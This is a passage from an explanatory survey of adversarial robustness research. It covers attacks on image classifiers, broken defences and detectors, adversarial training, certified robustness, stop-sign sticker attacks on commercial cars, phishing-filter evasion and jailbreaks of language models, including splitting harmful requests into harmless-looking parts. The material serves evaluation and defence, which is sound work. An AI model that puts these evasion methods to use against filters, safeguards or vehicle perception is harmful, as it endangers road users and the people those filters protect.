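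For any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy versions of a picture lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on the noisy pictures. A flat boundary is the best case, and any other shape with the same error rate puts errors nearer. This limit applies to the noisy pictures but not to the clean original, so exceptions are possible. Ford and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained on attacked digits resisted small aimed changes without getting any better in noise.

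The formula also shows that doubling the distance from 0.23 to about 0.47, with a flat boundary, would require the error rate in the same noise to fall from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million. Methods at the time were far from achieving that. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.15, it got 99.9% of the noisy training pictures right but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

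When a sign reader misreads a few signs in grainy night-time footage, testers have reason to worry about clean pictures too, because the regions that produce those errors reach much closer to clean pictures than the amount of grain suggests. This doesn't apply as neatly to every other kind of disturbance. Training on attacked pictures helped CIFAR-10 networks handle noise and blur, but it lowered their accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from about 85% to 55%.

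Small changes can also cause errors when no attacker is involved. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier that had been trained on noisy images. It classified 57% of the test images correctly under the heaviest noise, but only 10% of the published copies, which differed only in having been saved as compressed JPEG files. It labelled one noisy image a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed copy a submarine with 52% confidence, though a person would struggle to tell the two apart.

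## What attack research shows about finding errors

An attack such as PGD searches for errors near one picture. Anyone can confirm an error it finds by running the changed picture through the classifier, but when it finds none, either no error exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed it. There are too many possible pictures to check them all. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the most common budget, an l∞ size of 8/255, lets each number move up or down by eight brightness steps. That allows up to 17 values per number, or up to about 10^3780 pictures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

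Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried within the budget. This figure is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. The figure also depends on how researchers combine attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 3,000 of 10,000 pictures, and 1,000 of those pictures are the same for both. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they fool the model on 5,000 pictures, so the figure to report is 50%.

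Every such figure also depends on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Most research on image classifiers assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's weights and how any defence works. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences seemed to work only because they blocked the attacks their inventors tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

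One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient attack no information about how to change the pixel. The inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Athalye and his co-authors used the real encoding when they ran a picture through the network, but treated it as a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still useful enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

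Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice is unreliable for the next. The defence's inventors thought an attack covering many more choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Gradient masking tends to leave signs in a defence's own test results, when attacks don't perform as they should. With full access to the model, an attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and a white-box attack should do better than one that can't see the weights. Random guessing should not find errors that the gradient misses. Allowing larger changes to the picture should make an attack more successful, and an attack with no limit should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture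 with a different one. The thermometer results contained one of these signs. A version trained on attacked pictures supposedly kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but its accuracy was only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence after learning how it works. Almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Its attacks used only existing techniques and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of a model with no defence. The developers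 of twelve of the defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Often the inventors had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. One defence passed the network's output through log(exp(y)), which in exact arithmetic just gives back y. On a computer it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once the attackers removed that step. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately makes the output jump after tiny changes to the picture. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with training on attacked pictures. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy dropped to 0.16%. Training on attacked pictures works far better without this defence.

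A third defence relied on randomness in its classifier, which misclassified unchanged test pictures 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same picture until the classifier got it wrong.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. But results are hard to compare when every research group designs its own attack. AutoAttack, also from 2020, partly solves this problem. It runs four attacks, some with gradients and some without, and has no settings for a defender to choose badly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank models and excludes types of defence that merely make gradients harder for an attacker to use. The exclusions matter as much as the attacks because they limit the ranking to models on which a standard attack has a fair chance of finding the errors.

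Even a standard attack can fail because of the software that implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result they achieved together. One improved version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A company that tested its model with the weaker implementation could report high robustness without changing the model.

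### Detectors of adversarial inputs

Attacked pictures are hard to classify correctly, so researchers proposed many detectors to recognise them and refuse to answer, which might be easier. For the speed-limit reader, that would turn a silent error into a warning. But Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

A detector for adversarial examples published in 2019 failed, even though it worked on the attacks used to test it. It adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary pictures. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change do stop just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label back. PGD moves well past the boundary but produces abnormally high confidence, which the detector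 also checks for.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed for something in between. They picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attacked picture until the classifier gave it nearly the same scores. The inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the detector caught only 17% of these pictures. An extended version using ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary pictures. (The attack may work less well on a classifier trained on attacked pictures, a combination they left open.)

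### From a detector to a classifier

Florian Tramèr's 2021 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* gives a general reason to doubt such detectors. It proves that anyone with a robust detector for changes up to size ε could in principle build a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2.

Let f be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it either labels a picture or rejects it. Suppose f accepts a clean picture x and gives it the right label y, and that for every picture within ε of x it either answers y or rejects. Now build a new classifier g, which never rejects:

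1. Given a picture z, run f on it. If f accepts z, return the label f gives.
2. If f rejects z, search all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. If f accepts z, it must label it y, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search in step 2 will find a picture that f accepts, because f accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different picture w, but w is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so f must label it y too. In both cases, g gives the right answer.

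If a detector works for 75% of test pictures with a budget of 8/255, the theorem gives a classifier that works for at least 75% of them at 4/255. Nobody could run that classifier, because it might have to search around 10^2900 pictures, but the theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a claimed detection rate implies a classifier much more robust than any researchers have trained, the most likely explanation is that the detector's inventors tested it with a weak attack.

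Robust detectors may still be possible despite the theorem, because the implied classifier might exist even though nobody knows how to train it. More importantly for people who manage errors, the theorem covers only detectors that must withstand every change within ε. A detector that catches nine in ten of the errors caused by glare or a dirty lens can be worth having, even though a determined attacker could get past it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't require withstanding every such change either, so the failure of adversarial detectors is only weak evidence about it.

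### Training on attacked pictures

One defence has held up through a decade of attacks, although it gives only partial protection. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss on the worst change an attacker could make:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols are the same as for PGD, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Developers attack a batch of pictures with PGD, adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, then attack the next batch using the new weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each round takes about nine times as much computation.

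The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong, or the network learns to resist only weak attacks. The thermometer defence had this problem: the accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 80% to 30% under a better attack, while ordinary adversarial training kept about 50%. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of only two defences in the 2018 study whose claims held up. It still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

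That figure has since risen, mostly through larger networks and huge numbers of artificial training pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under AutoAttack in 2024 with 500 million training samples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best result of 75.28%, for a model that gets 93.6% of unattacked pictures right. The CIFAR-10 models it lists date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer model may have beaten that result.

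Bunzel also compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with normally trained models to measure how much clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary pictures without an attack, models lose in exchange for robustness. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to similar network |
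|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs than the robust ones. It is still rough, since Bunzel had to use a related network for about half the comparisons. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the most robust model makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model in the comparison, 6.4% against 0.5%. If attacks are rare, a developer who wants fewer errors overall could reasonably choose the ordinary model.

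### Pictures that people misread too

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes to see how much adversarial training could improve robustness. Their curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited, perfect-quality training images. They estimate that matching human performance would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors of the time.

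To find out where the missing 10% came from, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test pictures their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of them and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were no longer valid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the 727, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

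At 8/255, the assumption that a change doesn't alter the right answer evidently fails for part of the benchmark, at least when the attack targets a robust model. Such a model tends to misclassify a picture only when the attack changes it in ways that also matter to people. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

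Three raters from the team that built the model are a small and possibly biased sample, and the estimate of human accuracy assumes that people would correctly label every picture the model got right. But even if only half as many pictures are actually invalid, a perfect score on the benchmark would be the wrong target, because a classifier could reach it only by giving the original label to some pictures that now show something else. The gap between the model and people is still large, at about 17 points on the valid pictures.

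### Guarantees from noisy copies

An attack can show that a model is fragile, but proving that it is safe requires a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to some size will alter the label. The most widely known method for larger networks is randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is more than one half, no change with an l2 size below

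R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This is the flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with p equal to one minus the error rate in noise. It gives only an estimate for an ordinary classifier, but a guarantee for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change is the worst case. When the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, its noisy copies move with it, and the winning label's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R.

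Suppose a network labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph "cat", with σ = 0.25. The true probability p of that label is then at least 0.99, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. At that confidence, the smoothed classifier will still label the photograph "cat" after any change with an l2 size below 0.58.

The guarantee covers only changes with an l2 size below 0.58. The usual l∞ budget allows all 3,072 numbers to change by 8/255, which gives an l2 size of 1.74, three times the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies had agreed, the sample would have justified a radius of only about 0.95. More noise would widen the radius but also make the pictures harder to classify. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 100,000 runs of the network for one picture. Schwinn and colleagues add that certificates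 in general leave a large gap between the changes they can rule out and the changes with which attacks succeed.

The certificate also guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's label will stay the same, not that it is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes *Shadow Attack*, which exploits this by making changes that are larger than the certified limit but hard for people to see. The classifier then gives the altered picture a wrong label together with a "spoofed" certificate. Anyone who treated a large certified radius as a sign of a correct answer would trust that label.

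### Worst case and random changes

If nobody is attacking the system, it may be enough to know how often small random changes cause an error. Researchers call this probabilistic robustness. For a picture x with the right label y, it is

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random from changes up to size γ

Resistance to deliberate attacks and resistance to random noise can differ widely in the same model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both in 229 models trained in different ways for *PRBench*. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network got no test pictures right under AutoAttack, but it kept the right label 97.64% of the time under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Adversarial training raised the first figure to 46.34% and the second to 99.63%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves resistance to random changes "for free", and that there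 may be little practical need for methods that train only for random changes.

That conclusion depends on which pictures one counts. The figures for random noise include only pictures that the model classified correctly without noise, and adversarial training lowered that share from 94.85% to 83.83%. Multiplying that share by the percentage of those pictures still classified correctly in noise gives roughly the share of all test pictures classified correctly in noise. At a noise level of 0.03, the result is 93% for the ordinary network, 93% for one trained on uniformly noisy pictures and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the results are 45%, 66% and 80%. Adversarial training therefore reduces total errors only when the noise is fairly heavy.

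Probabilistic robustness is the more natural measure for a camera on an ordinary road, but its usefulness depends on the choice of noise. Tests with uniform or Gaussian noise reveal little about the effect of glare, which changes a whole region of a picture at once. Probabilistic robustness also doesn't measure safety against an attacker, who will look for the few changes in a hundred that cause an error.

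### Language models

Attacks on image classifiers are easier to study than attacks on large language models, which generate text in response to text. A language model has no fixed list of labels, and its users aren't limited to small changes to an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small enough change to the image produces a wrong label. Harmful text has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge it, and that model can make mistakes or be attacked itself.

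Searching for attacks on language models is also harder. Text changes in whole words or word pieces, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps. In a 2024 study that both position papers cite, people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Schwinn and colleagues point out that the weakness of automated search removes one of the best checks on a failed attack. An unlimited attack on an image classifier always succeeds if the software works, but automated attacks on language models often failed even against models with no defence. A low success rate could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Many leading models are also closed to outside researchers and change without notice, so others cannot repeat the test.

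Rando and colleagues discuss four objections. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. That seems fair, and it fits their own recommendation that a paper should either show a real vulnerability with clear potential for harm or study a narrow problem that others can measure. Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context and doesn't have to give a right answer. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

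Some companies instead surround a model with filters and other safeguards, hoping to make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard to test. Their worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to give testers access rather than to remove the safeguards.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case. Image defences support their caution, since thirteen had good results until someone designed an attack for each. However, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 47% to about 75% once researchers agreed on a perturbation budget and a standard attack. Language models have no equivalent of either, so a falling rate of successful jailbreaks could come from better models or from attacks that have not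 been adapted to them.

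## When a fooled classifier matters in deployment

Robust accuracy counts wrong labels on a computer. On a road or in an email filter, a wrong label is only one step on the way to harm, and five things have to be true before anyone suffers for it:

1. An input that fools the model exists.
2. An attacker produces it, or it occurs naturally.
3. It still fools the model through a camera, at changing distances and angles.
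4. The rest of the system doesn't correct the error.
5. Nobody notices in time.

The probability of harm is the product of the five probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. Engineers can try to estimate each one for glare or dirt. An attacker makes this harder because, if stickers fool the detector but not the car as a whole, the attacker can redesign them to fool both.

The existence of fooling inputs is the best supported of the five. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers misclassify about a quarter of images under attack, and someone who can alter physical objects can make much larger changes than those attacks allow. The evidence is weaker for commercial products, whose weights are secret. Earlier papers reported that attackers who can't see inside a model succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*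 reports that such attacks were less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

### What attackers do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could tell from the original, and found none. For example, someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

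Real attackers are limited by what they need to achieve. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop it or add a wide border because the viewers want the pirate to succeed. A spammer can compose a picture from scratch as long as the advertisement stays readable, and a malware author can rewrite anything that leaves the program working. None of them has to start from a randomly drawn example and stay within a small distance ε of it, as Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers assume. They acknowledge that a subtle change gives an attacker deniability and more time before detection. This is an advantage when attacking road signs, because drivers will notice a fallen sign but may ignore a few stickers.

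The available records also suggest that attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, and found none that came from adversarial examples. They then got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that are decades old.

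Both searches could easily miss gradient attacks. Such attacks, including PGD, tend to produce confident errors, and a phishing page that the detector classifies as legitimate with high confidence never reaches the uncertain pile. An incident gets into a database only if someone notices it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

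Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal may care more about the hours spent. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, still relies on the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It argues that the most practical attack is to make blind changes, without any access to the model. But an attacker can still be dangerous without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes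 to a file, tests them and keeps the best. This works much like a gradient attack, but the search is less efficient.

The case for expecting real attackers is strongest for email, because they write the whole input and can make money from it. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) considers rewording a message, without access to the filter's internals, to be the most realistic threat. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested an automated attack that changed about 22% of the words. It lowered the accuracy of one filter, a simple linear classifier, from 89% to 2.4%, fooling it on 431 of the 443 messages it had classified correctly. When the text was cleaned up before classification, the filter got 406 of those 431 right again. But the messages were built to fool the filter without the clean-up, and the history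 of image defences suggests that an attacker who knew about it would do better.

There is much less evidence that anyone wants to fool a sign reader. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases and noted that in some of them academics had attacked a production system without malice. Such cases show that the attack is possible but not who would carry it out.

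### What happens without an attacker

A self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading road signs even if nobody attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs on them. They therefore doubt that a classifier is worth having if it resists tiny changes to its input but does worse on ordinary signs.

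The usual argument for worst-case tests is that they also reveal errors that rain, glare or wear could cause. Ford and colleagues' results support this for camera grain, but not for a severe loss of contrast, which is roughly like the effect of fog.

The reply works better when the test searches through changes that can occur outdoors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review, lists attacks that use shadows and laser beams to fool systems that read road signs, without access to the model. Trees and lamp posts can cast shadows on signs without any attacker. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the small limit on pixel changes with models of natural variation learned from data. A search over shadows, rain and faded paint is harder to define than one over pixel values, but an engineer would learn more about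 the road from it.

### Stickers on a stop sign

An attack on a digital picture has to work for one list of numbers. A sticker has to work in every frame as the car approaches, so the attacker looks for a single pattern p that works well on average:

minimise over p: E[ L( M(p, s) ) ]

Here M(p, s) is a picture of the sign with the pattern on it, shown at size s against some background. L is a loss that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and E is the average over many sizes.

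Researchers disputed for years whether such patterns would work outdoors. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a 2016 paper first showed attacks in the physical world, a 2017 paper argued that they were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, and two other teams then produced more robust ones. The best known came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their target classifier gave the sign the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory pictures and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Other researchers responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene as well as label it, so an attack that fools a classifier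 may not fool a detector.

Later attacks did fool detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. But tests on commercial cars remained rare, and each covered only one model.

### Four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector and had already worked on detectors other than the one they were built for. They recreated each attack against two research detectors, printed the patterns, and drove the cars past the altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed-limit signs (one read both). With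 three attacks and two detectors, this made 30 combinations, and they tested each three times.

Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models. Results in those papers also poorly predicted which attacks would work on a car. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed every time, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

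Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer. They don't know why that car was so vulnerable, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older model.

They think memory explains much of the failure elsewhere. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide it has to succeed at every moment of the approach. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If f_j is the attack's success rate at moment j, then

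hiding succeeds with probability Π_j f_j

a false sign appears with probability 1 − Π_j (1 − f_j)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five moments, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and creating one works 97%. This reverses the usual ranking of attacks. For one published method with full access to the model, hiding a sign succeeded about three times as often as creating a false one when measured frame by frame. When the calculation includes memory, the hiding attack succeeds 45.1% of the time and the false-sign attack 87.6%.

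Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that didn't remember stop signs resisted all six attacks, and the car fooled by two of them did. The formula also multiplies the success rates as if the moments were independent. A pattern that defeats a detector at 30 metres may well defeat it at 25 too, which would make hiding easier than the formula predicts.

The parking-roof result may understate the danger at ordinary speeds, because Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph for safety. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, but about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second would succeed on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The team also tested only on sunny afternoons and left out attacks that turn one sign into another, such as a 30 into an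 80. The effect of those attacks depends on whether a later reading can replace an earlier one, as with the locked label at the edge of the village.

Some newer work has gone back to testing research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested attacks printed on A4 paper against a classifier trained on German traffic signs. Viewing angle made little difference, but the attack succeeded less often from further away, perhaps partly because the prints were small.

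### From detector to brakes

In an earlier study from the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested what happens after the detector fails. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated self-driving car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and drove it towards stop signs at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective attack had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but none of the attacks ever made the car cross the stop line.

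The 71.2% figure is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five furthest, that detector couldn't find the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

Other attacks had more effect on their detectors, but not at the distances where the car must start braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, and a tracker drops a sign only after several misses in a row. If the limit were six misses and frames failed independently, the chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive frames would be less than one in a million.

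Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car brakes and moves. They dropped the distances at which the car is too close to stop, because hiding the sign there has no effect, and the attacks were generally weakest at those distances anyway. They also changed the mix of sign sizes. Earlier attacks were optimised on all sizes equally, but a sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed sees each size s with a frequency proportional to 1/s². A sign 30 pixels wide is therefore four times as common as one 60 pixels wide. With both changes, the car drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. For the attack on the newest detector, the rate was 100% at 35 mph but only 10% at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment.

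The original result of zero violations also depended partly on the car's hard braking, which is not an obvious defence against stickers. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 instead of 6 metres per second squared, one of the unmodified attacks caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A gentler stop has to begin further away, where the attack works better.

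Researchers now more often test attacks in closed loop, where the simulated car's decisions change what it sees next. *AD²* (2026) explains that replaying recorded drives isn't enough because a wrong decision in a recording has no consequences. Scoring matters too. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts collisions and departures from the road separately from cars that stop and stay put, because only some of these failures to finish a route are likely to hurt anyone.

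Some of these attacks do get through the whole system and change how the car drives. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it towards a destination of the attacker's choice, adjusting them along the way. This worked on 34 of 39 routes in simulation, but the attacker has to stay in front of one particular car, which takes far more effort than placing a sticker. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on cars that share what their sensors detect. False data made the victim's software place a stopped vehicle outside the victim's lane, and in 4 of 10 simulated cases the car braked late.

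Filters for online content also have later stages. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The automated attack on the phishing filter needed about 78 queries per message, so such a layer could stop it before it fooled a classifier.

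### Time to notice

Drivers get little help in spotting a misread sign. In the parking-roof test, Wang and colleagues observed that all three cars that read speed limits showed the new limit only once the car was halfway past the sign. This timing is sensible because the limit applies from there, but the driver then has to compare the display with a sign that is no longer in view. A hidden stop sign is worse because the dashboard looks the same as it does on a road without one. In *Beyond Crash*, both cars obey traffic lights and stop signs throughout, so a passenger would have to notice that the route was wrong.

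The time available to react can also be very short. In the late-braking cases of *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still doing 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds to go, which is too little time for any driver to react. A detector built by the same researchers flagged the false data in all 22 runs, so software might have raised the alarm sooner, though an attacker who knew how the detector worked might avoid it.

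Email and web filtering usually allows more time for a decision than a moving car does, which is why the security company could send 9,000 doubtful pages to experts.

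## What a test score leaves uncertain

Even when nobody attacks a model, the people who deploy it need to know how often it will be wrong, and a test score is usually the best figure they have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat such a score as a contract about the model's average performance on future cases, provided those cases come from the same source as the training data. The score doesn't guarantee performance on any particular kind of case, or on cases from a different source. The test must also be large enough to measure the errors that matter, which is a problem if those errors are rare.

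### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model errs on a share p of cases, independently each time. The probability that it gets through n test cases without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a probability of just under 0.05, or about one in twenty, of making no errors in 3,000 trials. Someone who sees no errors in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For a small error rate p, the number of error-free trials needed is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free trials.

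A single error raises the number of trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the developers repair the model after that error, the old trials no longer count directly, because they were run on a different model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the same rule to whole AI systems. Evidence holds only for the configuration that produced it, so a new prompt, tool or model requires retesting whatever the change affects.

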